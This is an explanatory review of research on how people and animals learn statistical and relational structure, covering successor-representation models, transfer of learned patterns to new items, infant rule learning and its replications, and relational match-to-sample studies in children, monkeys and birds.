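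A stronger test is whether people with worse memory in one task also have blurrier expectations in the other. Of the 150 participants, 88 went on to do the key-pressing task on the modular graph. After the researchers excluded people whose β was zero or infinite, the two estimates had a rank correlation of 0.28 (p = 0.047), so differences on one measure account for only about 8% of the differences on the other. Noisy estimates for individuals could hide a stronger link, and the two tasks may also depend on partly different abilities.

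### The same model on tones and syllables

Benjamin and colleagues tested the maximum entropy model on new data, the familiarity judgements from their experiment with tones and syllables. The model, unlike exact counting, predicts their main finding that new steps seem more familiar if they stay within a community.

Across the different types of step, the maximum entropy model's predictions correlated with people's choices at 0.81, or 0.77 on average when the researchers repeatedly resampled the participants. Noise in the data limited the expected correlation for any model to about 0.84. The maximum entropy model did significantly better than direct transition probabilities, probabilities two steps apart, and a related network measure called communicability. But these correlations are based on averages for a handful of conditions, and even direct transition probabilities correlated significantly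 with the data. The comparison is most useful for new steps within a community, where the models disagree most.

One rival measure, hitting time, predicted people's choices just as well. It is the average number of steps a random walk takes to get from one item to another, and it does not involve memory. The data therefore support the idea that familiarity depends on distance in the network, but they do not show that memory errors are the cause.

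The researchers also used a much lower β of 0.06, which they took from earlier work on a comparable task and which their own data supported. At that value the previous sound gets only 6% of the weight, so associations reach much further back than at 0.30. Perhaps people blur more when sounds arrive four times a second than when they press keys at their own pace. If so, β depends on the task and is not a fixed property of someone's memory.

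Benjamin and colleagues also showed that a simple mechanism in the brain could do the calculation. Hebbian learning strengthens connections between neurons that are active at the same time. If the activity of neurons that respond to a sound fades exponentially, each new sound becomes linked to several earlier ones, most strongly to the most recent. On a stream of 50,000 sounds, this rule gave almost exactly the same estimates as the formula (a correlation above 0.99). Such a learner forms these links without mistaking one sound for another.

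### Forecasting instead of misremembering

The successor representation reaches the same expectations by looking forward. Peter Dayan introduced it in 1993 for reinforcement learning, the study of how people, animals and machines learn which actions lead to rewards. For each item, it stores a forecast of future visits to every item, and a discount factor, γ, between 0 and 1, sets how much later visits count. A visit on the next step counts fully, the one after counts γ, the next γ², and so on:

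M = A + γA² + γ²A³ + … = A(I − γA)^−1

This is the maximum entropy formula without the factor in front. If γ = e^−β, then Â = (1 − γ)M, so the two tables differ only by a constant factor. A β of 0.30 corresponds to a γ of 0.74. In the prism, the forecast starting from the cat is 0.79 visits to the dog, 0.72 to the cup and 0.49 to the jug. Dividing these by their total gives the same estimates as before.

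The forecast is useful because it separates where a person will go from what they will find there. If the jug is worth 10 points and everything else is worth nothing, the value of being at the cat is 0.49 × 10 = 4.9 points. The value of being at the cup is higher, at 7.9 points, because the cup is in the same triangle as the jug. If the reward moves to another picture, the learner can work out new values without relearning the network.

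The same table can therefore come from someone who tries to predict the next item and gets it wrong, or from someone who deliberately predicts several steps ahead. Lynn and colleagues ran the n-back task partly to separate these accounts. They found that people make memory errors, but the same people could also be predicting several steps ahead.

Kahn and colleagues suggest three reasons why people might forecast so far ahead in a task that requires only the next key press. Long-range forecasting may be a general habit that helps in other tasks, such as planning a route. People may prepare movements several steps in advance, as they do when they can see a run of upcoming cues. Or they may be trying to estimate only the next step, with longer-range expectations distorting the estimate, as in the maximum entropy model.

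### Learning the forecast one item at a time

The formula gives the finished forecast, but people have to build it from a continuous stream. They could do this in several ways, which all end with roughly the same table but differ in how expectations change from one trial to the next.

In bootstrapping, the learner updates its forecast from one item using its current forecast from the next. Suppose the learner starts with an empty table and sees pictures of a cat, dog, jug, cup, cat and dog, in that order. When the jug follows the dog, the forecast of the jug from the dog rises from 0 to 0.1, given a learning rate of 0.1. The forecast of the jug from the cat doesn't change, because the cat is no longer the previous picture. It changes only when the dog follows the cat a second time and the learner uses its forecast from the dog to update its forecast from the cat. With γ = 0.8, the forecast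 of the jug from the cat then becomes 0.1 × 0.8 × 0.1, or 0.008.

The other uses eligibility traces. Each picture leaves a marker that fades over time, and the learner updates the forecasts of every picture whose marker is still present. When the jug first appears, the cat's marker might still be at 0.6, so its forecast for the jug rises immediately to 0.06. A parameter called λ sets how long the markers last. At λ = 0 the learner only bootstraps. At λ = 1 the bootstrapping steps cancel each other out, and nearly all the learning comes from the traces.

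Most earlier research had assumed pure bootstrapping, which requires the brain to compute a separate error for every item that might come up later. Many researchers doubt that the brain can deliver so many different signals. Traces need much less, because they only strengthen the links between recent items and the current one, as the Hebbian rule for sounds does.

In *Human Behavior is Best Predicted by a Novel Successor Representation Learning Rule*, Kahn, Bassett and Daw (2024) found that a trace-only rule predicted response times on the modular graph better than pure bootstrapping did. Kahn and colleagues (2025) added the tally of recent items, which the earlier comparison had left out, and let λ vary. The best-fitting values of λ were 0.75 on the modular graph, 0.64 on the lattice and 0.79 on random graphs. Trace-only versions, with λ fixed at 1, fitted significantly worse on all three.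 People therefore seem to rely mostly on traces, perhaps with some bootstrapping.

Two checks that do not depend on a fitted learner support a similar but less complete conclusion. The first is the 30-millisecond speed-up in the short stretches of the stream where one item had followed another with a third in between, which traces predict and bootstrapping alone does not. The second tests for bootstrapping, which predicts that if T has followed B, and B then follows S, the learner will expect T more strongly after S. Kahn and colleagues measured a difference of only about 3.5 milliseconds, which was not reliable. But they had just 15,493 examples of such stretches, against 94,000 for the trace test, and could not rule out an effect as large as 30 milliseconds. The evidence for bootstrapping therefore comes only from the fitted values of λ, and an untested trace-only rule might fit as well.

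They also tested a third method, in which people learn only direct transitions and calculate the long-range forecast from them when they need it. It explained nothing that the other learners didn't already explain.

The average fitted γ ranged from 0.72 to 0.89, so forecasts reached roughly 3.5 to 9.4 steps ahead. The value of 0.74 implied by the maximum entropy fits is near the lower end of that range. People's forecasts kept changing with the latest part of the stream, even after 500 trials. When Kahn and colleagues used the forecast on its own, a version that learned from trial to trial predicted response times better than one that had the finished table from the start. When they included the recency tally, the learning version still did better for the lattice and random graphs, but its advantage was no longer significant for the modular graph (p = 0.28).

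The temporal context model is a theory of why people who recall one word from a list tend to recall its neighbours next. It uses a slowly changing memory of recent items that works much like a set of eligibility traces. When every item appears only once, the model amounts to learning a successor representation. When items repeat, as they do constantly in a random walk, the model and successor representation learning predict different changes from trial to trial. Kahn and colleagues suggest that memory experiments with repeated items could show whether people rely on the same mix of traces and bootstrapping when they recall lists.

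### A table with the items built in

Both models store a table with a number for each pair of items, which makes 36 numbers for the prism and 225 for the 15 key combinations. Each number is how strongly the learner expects one item after another, such as the dog after the cat. The table doesn't explicitly represent the two triangles, or that the cat and the cup occupy matching positions in them. An observer could work this out from the numbers, but the learner in these models never does.

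Suppose someone who has learned the prism now sees six new pictures, say a tree, a rose, a fern, a boat, a car and a train, linked in the same way. The table has no rows or columns for them, so in these models learning starts over, and the second prism takes as long to learn as the first. If people learn the second one faster, they must have kept something that these models do not store. Other models are designed to keep it by learning the regularity separately from the items.

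The same limit applies to the models' prediction that people will find some steps familiar without having encountered them. The learner can only infer new links between items it has already seen. It expects the jug after the cat because it has seen both near the dog, but it could not form expectations about a picture that had never appeared in the stream.

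## Whether learned structure carries over to new items

Transfer means using structure learned from one set of items to learn another, and it shows that someone has learned more than the items themselves. Learning the second set faster does not prove transfer, since people get better at most tasks with practice. A good test therefore compares new items that follow the old structure with new items that follow a different one. Practice should help with both, so a difference between them must come from the structure. Even if people find the old structure harder to learn than the different one, they must have kept something from the first set that does not depend on the items.

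### New shapes, old orientation

In *Structure transfer and consolidation in visual implicit learning*, Garber and Fiser (2025) ran such a test with shapes in a grid. Adults watched 160 scenes online, for two seconds each. The scenes contained six hidden pairs of shapes, all horizontal for half of the participants and all vertical for the rest. After a two-minute break, everyone watched 96 scenes made from new shapes, which formed two horizontal and two vertical pairs. The instructions did not mention pairs.

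Participants then saw real pairs alongside false ones that combined shapes from different pairs, and chose the more familiar. Someone guessing would get 50%. Afterward, they described what they had noticed. Of the 226 people in the analysis, 34 mentioned pairs, and Garber and Fiser classed their knowledge as explicit. The other 192 did not, so whatever they had learned was implicit. The researchers excluded three more people who had noticed the shared orientation, so even the explicit learners knew only that there were pairs, and did not report what the pairs had in common.

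The table shows average scores on the new pairs, including those from four further experiments that changed the break or the instructions.

| Break between phases | Knowledge of pairs | People | Same orientation as before | Other orientation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 minutes | Implicit | 192 | 49.1% | 57.8% |
| 2 minutes | Explicit | 34 | 67.6% | 58.1% |
| 2 minutes, told about pairs at the start | Explicit | 36 | 72.9% | 52.8% |
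| 12 hours, with sleep | Implicit | 140 | 58.8% | 46.8% |
| 12 hours, with sleep | Explicit | 21 | 66.7% | 51.2% |
| 12 hours, awake | Implicit | 150 | 51.8% | 52.8% |
| 12 hours, awake | Explicit | 20 | 70.0% | 62.5% |
| 24 hours, with sleep | Implicit | 145 | 59.1% | 48.1% |
| 24 hours, with sleep | Explicit | 23 | 80.4% | 69.6% |

After two minutes, implicit learners had learned some of the new pairs in the other orientation but showed no sign of learning those in the orientation they had been watching. The difference was reliable (p = 0.030) but small, at 0.20 standard deviations (d = 0.20). A repeat with pairs on the two diagonals gave nearly the same result for 212 implicit learners (d = 0.18, p = 0.049). *Pre-Training Leads to a Structural Novelty Effect in Spatial Visual Statistical Learning*, an earlier conference abstract, describes the same tendency in 170 people. Garber and Fiser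 suggest that memories of the old horizontal pairs overlap with new horizontal pairs and interfere with learning them.

The 34 explicit learners showed the opposite tendency. They scored above chance on pairs in the old orientation and not reliably above chance on pairs in the other, but the difference between the two scores was not significant (d = 0.19, p = 0.54). It became significant only when Garber and Fiser pooled the explicit learners from several experiments (d = 0.34, p = 0.011). Better evidence for immediate transfer comes from the 36 people who were told at the start that each shape would have a partner in a fixed position. They learned pairs in the old orientation better than pairs in the other (d = 0.64, p = 0.001), although the instructions did not say that the pairs shared an orientation.

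### After a night's sleep

In the experiments with a 12-hour break, some participants did the first phase at 9 pm and came back at 9 am after sleeping, and others did it at 9 am and came back at 9 pm without sleeping. The pattern reversed for implicit learners who had slept: they now learned pairs in the old orientation better than pairs in the other orientation (d = 0.24, p = 0.027). Implicit learners who had stayed awake learned neither kind. Another group slept and returned after 24 hours, at the same time of day as the participants who had stayed awake. Their results matched those of the other sleepers (d = 0.23, p = 0.021), so the time of the test does not explain the reversal.

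Sleep changed the kind of pair that implicit learners learned, but it did not help them learn more overall. Their average across the two orientations was between 52% and 54% in all four experiments. Garber and Fiser think that sleep reorganises the memories so that people store orientation as a separate feature and can use it to find new pairs. Testing this would require recordings of brain activity.

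It is less certain that sleep matters, rather than time alone. When Garber and Fiser compared the implicit groups directly, both groups that had slept differed significantly from the two-minute group, but neither differed significantly from the group that had stayed awake. The awake group's scores fell between the others, as they would if the interference wears off with time and sleep adds a modest benefit. The longer experiments also lost many more people. They analysed 226 of 251 recruits in the two-minute experiment, but only 161 of 259 in the 12-hour experiment with sleep. They ran the experiments one after another and did not assign people to them at random, so they cannot rule out that different conditions attracted different people.

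### Awareness or strength of learning

Tabas and colleagues, a group that includes Fiser, later described the people who transferred at once as stronger learners whose knowledge was still implicit. These may be the same people as the explicit learners in the earlier account, who knew the first set of pairs better (67.9% against 55.0%) and none of whom reported the orientation rule. But the two explanations for the transfer differ.

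To separate the effect of awareness from that of the amount learned, Garber and Fiser selected implicit learners whose scores on the first set matched those of the explicit learners. After two minutes, these people still learned the other orientation better than the old one, which suggests that awareness matters more. But the first set had only 24 trials, and someone guessing throughout would get at least 16 right about 8% of the time, so some of the matched people were probably just lucky. Garber and Fiser reply that lucky guessers would be unlikely to produce a reliable pattern opposite to that of the explicit learners. However, the whole implicit group showed that pattern, so its luckier members probably would too. The experiment in which people were told about the pairs avoids this problem, though it also lacked random assignment.

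In the reviews that *eLife* published with the article, one reviewer objected that choosing the more familiar pair is a deliberate judgement, which suits people with explicit knowledge, and that a less direct test might have revealed immediate transfer in implicit learners as well. Garber and Fiser added a note that other measures could give different results. The same reviewer pointed out that nobody knows when the explicit learners became aware of the pairs, because they were only questioned at the end. Garber and Fiser answered that asking earlier might have made people aware, which their own experiment with instructions had shown to be easy. Another reviewer was mainly concerned about the small explicit groups and the lack of experimental control, and also asked them to state that they had not preregistered the study, which they did.

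The scoring is another weakness. The false pairs in horizontal trials consisted of shapes from vertical pairs, and vice versa. Someone who came to prefer shapes from horizontal pairs would therefore do well on horizontal trials and badly on vertical ones, even without knowing any pairs. Garber and Fiser noticed that scores for the two orientations were negatively correlated, increasingly so as the test went on, so they used only the first eight of the 16 trials on new pairs. That leaves each person with about four trials per orientation. They made this choice after seeing the first experiment's data, but kept it for the later experiments.

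### Learning the pairs without the rule

In those experiments, the only evidence that people had learned the general pattern was its effect on new shapes. Szabó and Fiser (2025), in *Decoupling levels of learning*, tried to measure people's knowledge of pairs separately from their knowledge of a rule about pairs. They analysed data from 45 adults who had watched 288 scenes containing six pairs of shapes. In the first half, all the shapes were grey. In the second half, each shape was blue or green, and the two members of a pair always had different colours. Neighbouring shapes from different pairs could share a colour, so only someone who knew which shapes belonged together could see the rule.

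In one test, participants chose between real and false pairs shown in grey. In another, they chose between two coloured scenes. Both scenes contained real pairs, but only one followed the colour rule. Szabó and Fiser report that some participants learned both the pairs and the rule, some learned only the pairs, and some learned little. Learning the pairs well seemed to be necessary for learning the rule. Hierarchical Bayesian models, which infer particular facts and general rules together, would predict this.

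The evidence for three kinds of learner is preliminary. The researchers formed the groups from scores on the colour test alone, using a method that would divide people into groups even if their abilities varied smoothly. Two of the groups scored below chance on that test, so preferences for certain colour layouts probably affected their choices. The shapes stayed the same throughout, so nobody yet knows whether the people who learned the rule would use it to learn new pairs.

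### Kitchens, then forests

An easier form of transfer replaces each item with another of the same kind. Brady and Oliva (2008), in *Statistical Learning Using Real-World Scenes*, showed people a 20-minute stream of 1,000 photographs from 12 categories, such as kitchens, forests and bridges. The categories formed four triplets, each in a fixed order, which might be kitchen, forest, bridge. Participants had to press a key whenever the same picture appeared twice in a row, which gave them no reason to think about categories. Afterwards they chose between real triplets and false ones.

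When the same 12 pictures appeared throughout, people chose the real triplets 86.6% of the time. When every triplet, including those in the test, used new photographs, people chose correctly 61.3% of the time. A third group also saw new photographs but was tested on triplets of words, such as "mountain, bathroom, street", and scored 61.1%. Nobody reported noticing any structure. Each group had only ten people, but the word test shows that people did not rely entirely on colours or textures that photographs of one category share.

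The participants learned transition probabilities between categories. They already knew the categories, so they could recognise a new kitchen as a kitchen. The probabilities they learned would not help them with categories missing from the stream, such as deserts and harbours. Brady and Oliva similarly note that their results do not show whether people learn rules that apply to any new item.

In a fourth experiment, 15 people saw the same 12 pictures repeatedly and then took the word test. They scored 61.5% (p = 0.050), which Brady and Oliva interpret as evidence that people learn about categories even when they could learn about pictures instead. But someone who has seen only one picture of a mountain could recall that picture when reading "mountain", so the participants may have learned only about the pictures.

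Emberson and Rubinstein (2016), in *Statistical Learning Is Constrained to Less Abstract Patterns in Complex Sensory Input*, made the two levels easier to separate by using four pictures from each of four categories. When dogs always followed birds but any dog could follow any bird, people learned the link between the categories. When a particular dog always followed a particular bird, people tended to learn the links between individual animals instead, although the link between categories was just as reliable. People failed to learn the links when particular photographs of one animal predicted particular photographs of another, so they did not simply prefer the most detailed pattern available.

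Categories can also hinder learning. Ganea, Garber and colleagues (2026), in *Tracking Visual Statistical Learning with Steady-State Visual Evoked Potentials*, showed 51 adults triplets of cartoon animals. In one condition each triplet contained animals of a single kind, such as three bears, and in another all 12 animals were of different kinds. In both, people later responded faster to the last animal in a triplet, a sign that they had learned the order. In a third condition, four kinds of animal were scattered across the triplets, and people showed no reliable speed-up. The transitions between individual pictures were equally predictable in all three conditions, so the misleading categories probably made them harder to learn.

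### Items that share a context

People can also form new categories from exposure. "Coffee" and "tea" rarely appear side by side, but both often follow "a cup of", so someone could learn that they are the same kind of word. Psychologists call the link between items that share contexts a paradigmatic relation. Learning these relations would make transfer much easier, because what someone learns about one member of the group could apply to the rest.

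In *Can Paradigmatic Relations be Learned Implicitly?*, Yim, Savic and colleagues had people listen passively to a stream that contained both ordinary pairs and items with shared partners. The listeners learned the pairs but not the paradigmatic relations between items with the same partner. In a new group told to attend to the items, those who learned the pairs especially well also learned the relations. *Limitations of Statistical Learning*, also by Yim, Savic and colleagues, reports a similar result from a visual search task in which different targets appeared among the same arrangement of distractors. Most people learned the simple regularities, but those who learned which targets shared an arrangement were mainly people who noticed that arrangements were repeating. Noticing this may have helped them learn the relations, or attentive people may have been better at both noticing and learning.

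These failures seem to conflict with Luo and Zhao's finding that people who saw the pairs A–B and B–C came to associate A with C without being aware of the pairs. The direction of the links may explain the difference. After seeing A–B and B–C, a person shown A can expect B and then C. When A and B both lead to C, looking ahead from A never leads to B, so a learner would have to compare what follows A with what follows B, which is harder than following a chain.

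### Patterns that move and turn

People sometimes transfer a narrower pattern than the experimenter had in mind. In a set of online experiments, about 50 people per group learned to sort sequences of four images into three categories, with feedback after each answer. The images varied in two features, such as colour and spikiness, each with four levels, so they formed a four-by-four grid. Each category was a path through the grid, such as diagonally up to the right, then left, then diagonally down to the right. The starting point changed from trial to trial, so participants had to recognise a path wherever it lay. Other groups learned categories of sounds, or of positions of a star on the screen.

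The experimenters then rotated the paths by 90, 180 or 270 degrees and stopped giving feedback. Leaving aside participants who appeared to guess, 35 of the 41 people who had learned star positions used both dimensions, and so treated a rotated path as the same category. None of the 38 people who had learned images or the 26 who had learned sounds did this. They had tracked only one feature, such as whether each image in a path was spiky or smooth, because the order of that feature was enough to answer correctly in training. They then applied the same kind of pattern to images that varied in transparency and squareness, which they had never had to sort. Their learning carried over to new features, but it left out the information needed to recognise a rotation.

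Linking images and sounds to positions in space let participants recognise the rotations. New participants learned which screen position went with each image or sound, and practised the categories with positions, before they learned the categories in images or sounds. Of those who did not guess, 36 of 40 then used both dimensions for images, and 29 of 37 did for sounds. Their training also included some paths turned by 90 degrees, which made tracking a single feature useless. But a group that got the same training after matching images with sounds, instead of with positions, mostly guessed. The benefit therefore came from the link to positions, since examples of rotation alone were not enough.

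### "Ga ti ga"

In 1999, Marcus and colleagues tested whether infants learn a pattern independently of the syllables in it. Seven-month-olds listened for two minutes to three-syllable sentences that followed either an ABA pattern, such as "ga ti ga" and "li na li", or an ABB pattern, such as "ga ti ti". They then heard sentences made entirely of new syllables, such as "wo fe wo" and "wo fe fe". Fifteen of the 16 infants listened longer to the unfamiliar pattern, and average listening times were 9.0 seconds for the unfamiliar pattern and 6.3 seconds for the familiar one. In a further experiment, infants also distinguished ABB from AAB. Both contain an immediate repeat, so infants could not have told them apart just by noticing a repeat, but they could have done so by noticing whether it came first or last.

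No transition between the new syllables had occurred in training, so the infants could not have used transition probabilities to tell which sentences fitted the pattern. Marcus and colleagues concluded that infants learn rules with variables, such as "the third item is the same as the first", which apply to any items. Researchers who emphasise statistics reply that an unlimited number of rules fit any set of examples, so the learner's choice of rule still needs explaining.

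The examples a learner sees could determine how broadly it generalizes a rule. Overlan, Jacobs and Piantadosi (2017), in *Learning abstract visual concepts via probabilistic program induction*, used objects made of three parts in a row, chosen from five kinds of part. An ABB rule with two different parts allows 20 objects, but only four if the first part must always be the same particular one. Suppose a learner sees three objects that all begin with that part. If objects are drawn at random, each has a probability of 1/4 under the narrow rule and 1/20 under the broad one, so the three together are 5³ = 125 times as likely under the narrow rule. Earlier experiments found that infants learn the rule that the examples best support.

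Overlan and colleagues combined the two approaches in a model that treats each rule as a small program. The program for ABA picks one part at random, then a different one, and outputs them in the order first, second, first. The model uses Bayesian inference to balance a preference for short programs against how well they fit the examples. The researchers tested it on 120 adults, who each saw three objects and then judged whether 24 others belonged with them. The model predicted these judgements better than two models that compared objects by overall similarity, and the results suggested that people use variables without treating them as an extra complication. But the three examples stayed on the screen throughout, and the experimenters had asked participants to look for what the objects had in common, so the experiment shows how adults choose between possible rules but gives little evidence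 about what people learn by listening to a stream.

The infant results are now in doubt. *Robustness of the rule-learning effect in 7-month-old infants* describes a replication in which four laboratories tested 96 infants with the original method and recordings. The infants listened equally long to both kinds of sentence. The same article cites a meta-analysis that found the effect depends on the type of material, including whether infants hear speech or other sounds. *Brief Report* describes a follow-up of 86 infants from *ManyBabies 3* (2025), a multi-laboratory study of rule learning. The infants did a version of the ABA and ABB task twice, six months apart, and the analysis found no evidence that they had learned the rule.

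Dozens of other experiments, with different sounds, pictures, ages and species, have reported learning of this kind, so the new results do not show that infants are incapable of it. But they do weaken the argument that infants must have rules with variables because two minutes of syllables is enough to reveal them. Adults have much less trouble with ABA patterns, but that doesn't show how they came to recognize when two items are the same, whether through exposure, language or something else.

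## Experiments in which people and animals compare relations

To recognise an ABA pattern, a learner has to notice that the first and third syllables are the same. To compare relations, the learner has to take a further step and notice that the members of one pair are related in the same way as the members of another. In 1983 the psychologist David Premack proposed a test of this step, relational match-to-sample, which researchers have since given to children, apes, monkeys and birds.

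In ordinary match-to-sample, a participant sees a sample picture, such as a triangle, and chooses between another triangle and a star. Pigeons, honeybees and ten-month-old infants can do this, perhaps just by remembering the sample and choosing it when it appears again. In the relational version, two identical apples go with two identical cups (AA with BB), and a cat and a ball go with a cup and a shoe (CD with EF).

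Neither choice contains an item from the sample, so remembering the sample's items does not help. When the cards show shapes, a participant could still match them by appearance, such as two triangles with two stars because both have points, but this leads to the wrong card as often as the right one.

### Tens of thousands of trials

Adults and children over about five usually pass tests that require comparing relations without training, but most younger children do not. In one experiment by Hochmann and colleagues, five- and six-year-olds passed a test of eight trials with feedback, while three- and four-year-olds failed. Kroupin and Carey (2022) report in *You cannot find what you are not looking for* that some animals have failed after as many as 60,000 trials.

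Truppa, Piano Mortari and colleagues (2011), in *Same/Different Concept Learning by Capuchin Monkeys in Matching-to-Sample Tasks*, trained five capuchins on a touchscreen, with food pellets for correct answers. The monkeys began with only four displays of two icons each. Three of them learned these after 4,839 to 20,170 trials, but none could immediately do the same with new displays, probably because they had memorised which displays went together.

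The researchers then used 288 displays at a time, which made memorising much harder. With two icons per display, all five monkeys were still at chance after 9,600 trials. With four icons, only one female, Roberta, learned the task. She needed 21,888 trials to reach about 70% correct, on top of more than 22,000 in earlier stages. She then scored 66% on new four-icon displays, 68% on two-icon displays and 67% on sixteen-icon displays, all above the 50% expected from guessing.

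Roberta may have matched displays by how varied they looked. Baboons trained with 16 icons seem to do this, because their scores fell to chance when the researchers reduced the number to two. Roberta succeeded with two icons, which suggests she did not need such a strong contrast in variety. But two different icons still look more varied than two identical ones, and she was only one monkey out of five.

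Other animals have learned faster with different preparation. Kroupin and Carey describe experiments in which crows and parrots first learned to match cards by colour, identity, number and size. In their first session of relational matching, the crows chose correctly on 83% of the full relational trials and the parrots on 72%. They got no feedback on those trials, but easier trials with feedback came in between and may have helped. In Premack's own work, three chimpanzees that had learned a system of physical symbols, including ones for "same" and "different", passed the test, and two without that training failed.

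Telling whether items are the same or different is easier than matching one relation to another. *Comparative Cognition Research Demonstrates the Similarity between Humans and Other Animals* describes pigeons that learned to peck on one side when all the icons in a display matched and on the other when they all differed. The pigeons did the same with new icons.

### A missing concept or a wrong guess

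Kroupin and Carey consider two ways experience could explain why four-year-olds fail. The children may not yet have a mental representation of "same" and "different" that they can use to compare pairs, such as a single symbol that works like the word "same". Or they may have one but not guess that the game is about it, because they have a different inductive bias, which is a tendency to favour some explanations before seeing any evidence. For example, a child who expects shape and colour to matter might keep looking for pointy things.

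To separate these explanations, Kroupin and Carey tried to change what children looked for without teaching them anything about "same" or "different". They gave three groups of four-year-olds eight trials of an ordinary matching game. One group matched cards by the number of figures on them, another by the figures' size, and the third matched identical figures. The experimenter corrected any mistakes, then gave the children eight trials of relational matching without feedback. A fourth group did only the relational trials.

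| Game before the test | Children who passed, out of 24 | Average score |
|---|---|---|
| None | 1 | 41% |
| Matching by number | 7 | 64% |
| Matching by size | 5 | 66% |
| Matching identical figures | 2 | 54% |

Children passed if they got at least seven of the eight trials right. Someone guessing would do so 3.5% of the time, so about one child in each group should pass by luck. Kroupin and Carey argue that eight trials of matching by size could not have created a concept of sameness, so the children who passed must already have had it. The game probably taught them that shape and colour were not the answer, so they looked for something else. Matching identical figures rewarded the children in that group for what they were already doing, since 21 of the 24 made no mistakes.

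Other results fit this explanation. The number and size games also made adults more likely to match relations in an ambiguous version of the test, but the identical-figures game did not. Adults already know what "same" means, so the games can only have changed what they looked for. Kroupin also found that four-year-olds passed without any training when the figures in the test differed only in size, so shape and colour could not distract them.

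The number game provides slightly weaker evidence than the size game because its cards showed either one figure or three identical ones, so some children may have learned to look for identical figures. Most children failed after either game. Kroupin and Carey accept that some of these children may lack the concept, but such brief training might also have failed to change what they looked for.

### Toddlers who outdo three-year-olds

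In a 2016 study by Walker, Bridgers and Gopnik, children between 18 and 30 months old inferred a same-different rule that three-year-olds missed. This suggests that children don't simply gain the same-different concept with age, because older children would then be no worse at using it.

The task uses a box that plays music or lights up when the right objects are on it. Some toddlers see two identical blocks set off the box and two different blocks fail to, while others see the reverse. Each child then chooses between a new identical pair and a new mixed pair to make the box go. Walker and Gopnik had earlier found that 18-month-olds choose correctly after only two demonstrations.

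One proposed reason for the decline is that learning nouns draws three-year-olds' attention to individual objects. If so, children learning a language that emphasizes verbs more might show a smaller decline. *The paradox of relational development is not universal* tests this idea with children learning Mandarin and concludes that abstract reasoning develops differently across cultures. This difference would be hard to explain if three-year-olds were simply too young to have the concept.

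The toddlers' task is easier than relational match-to-sample in one respect. The same relation is correct throughout, so a child can learn to choose identical blocks without comparing pairs. Critics have also suggested that children respond to how uniform a pair looks. Walker and Gopnik (2017) argue against this in *More than meets the eye*, but the dispute has continued.

The setting matters for other relations too. Goddu and Gopnik, in *Toddlers and preschoolers use relational concepts to solve problems*, describe preschoolers who quickly learned relations such as "bigger than" when they saw someone cause a change from one state to another. When there was no cause to explain, the children went back to matching objects.

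### Four-year-olds who pass

The usual claim that four-year-olds fail relational match-to-sample needs qualifying. Shivaram, Shao and colleagues (2026), in *The Role of Language in Forming the Concepts Same and Different*, gave the test to 79 four-year-olds without training or feedback. The children averaged 66% to 68%, whether the sample cards all showed identical shapes, all showed different shapes, or were a mix of the two. Another 31 children did 16 trials of the mixed version and averaged 72%.

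The pictures may explain why these children did better than those in Kroupin and Carey's experiment. Shivaram and colleagues used familiar shapes such as circles and triangles, while the earlier experiment used unusual shapes that never appeared twice and may have drawn attention to themselves. Shivaram and colleagues also asked which card was "more like" the sample instead of which card "goes with" it. They excluded 20 children who failed simple matching trials, which probably raised the average.

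Kroupin and Carey would count such differences as support for their account, because changing the pictures could not give children a new concept. Shivaram and colleagues put more weight on whether children have the concept. After the test, they asked children to explain their choices. In the second experiment, children who used "same" or "different" in both explanations had scored 98%, and those who used neither word had scored 58%. The gap in the first experiment was smaller (79% against 64%) and not significant (p = 0.079).

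Knowing the words may help children pass, but working out the task may also help them explain it when an adult asks. Some children passed without using either word. Better evidence comes from Christie and Gentner, who in 2014 taught three-year-olds to label pairs as "same" or "different". The children then passed a version of the test in which the sample always showed identical shapes. As in the music-box task, though, they could have passed by always choosing the identical pair.

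### Lining up the parts

Adults already know common relations, so to study how they learn a relation, researchers have to invent one. In *Comparison and Mapping Facilitate Relation Discovery and Predication*, Doumas and Hummel (2013) showed 20 undergraduates drawings of three "cells" in a circle. The cells with thicker membranes had rounder nuclei in one category and longer, thinner nuclei in the other.

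The rule was a relation between relations, because participants had to compare the cells by membrane thickness and by roundness and see whether the two orders agreed. They could not find the answer from a single cell, since a membrane of the same thickness might be the thickest in one drawing and the thinnest in another.

Everyone first sorted 40 drawings into categories, with feedback on each, and performed no better than chance. Then all the participants saw two drawings from the same category. Half had to map one onto the other, saying which cell in the first corresponded to which in the second and why, without feedback. The other half studied the two drawings for a minute. Everyone then sorted 40 more drawings with feedback and six new ones without it.

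| Task with the two drawings | Score on the next 40 | Score on six new drawings |
|---|---|---|
| Map one onto the other | 77% | 83% |
| Study them | 48% | 42% |

Seven of the ten people in the mapping group lined up the cells correctly, and they were the only participants who could state the rule at the end. So people could see 80 drawings with feedback, study two members of a category side by side, and still not learn the rule.

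In a second experiment, 64 people sorted drawings of triangles. The rule linked a triangle's width to its tilt. People do not usually think of tilt as something to compare, so half of the participants first described how the triangles in one drawing differed. Of the 16 people who did this and then mapped two drawings, 14 could state the rule. Only three of the 16 who mapped without describing the differences could state it, and none of the 32 who did no mapping could. It seems that people must notice the simple relations before they can find a link between them, but that noticing them is not enough.

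The experimenters randomly assigned participants to do the mapping, so the results are good evidence that the task helps. It is less clear that correct mapping causes the discovery. Someone who notices that thick membranes go with round nuclei in both drawings can use that fact to line up the cells, so some people may map correctly because they have already found the rule. Doumas and Hummel designed the experiments to test DORA, a computer model that discovers relations by comparing examples and predicts that mapping comes before discovery.

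### Who's winning?

Mapping examples works when every member of a category shares a relation, but people often struggle when members only tend to share relations. In *Feature- vs. Relation-Defined Categories* (Kittur, Hummel and Holyoak, 2004), about half of the participants failed to learn categories in which each relation held only most of the time, even after 600 trials. Participants had no such trouble with relations that always held, or with categories defined by features, including those whose features held only most of the time.

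In *Making Probabilistic Relational Categories Learnable*, Jung and Hummel (2014) found a simple way to help people learn these categories. Each of their pictures showed a circle and a square. The table lists the four kinds of picture in category A and shows which shape ranked higher on each relation.

| Picture | Larger | Darker | Above | In front |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Circle | Circle | Circle | Square |
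| 2 | Circle | Circle | Square | Circle |
| 3 | Circle | Square | Circle | Circle |
| 4 | Square | Circle | Circle | Circle |

In category B, the circle and square swap places. Any one relation gives the right category 75% of the time, and someone who counted all four would always be right. But people who had to sort the pictures into A and B needed 453 trials on average to reach 87.5% correct on two consecutive blocks of 16. Other participants, who saw the same pictures and pressed the same keys but had to say whether the circle or the square was "winning", needed 211. The real gap may be larger, because Jung and Hummel counted people who never learned as if they had succeeded on the last block.

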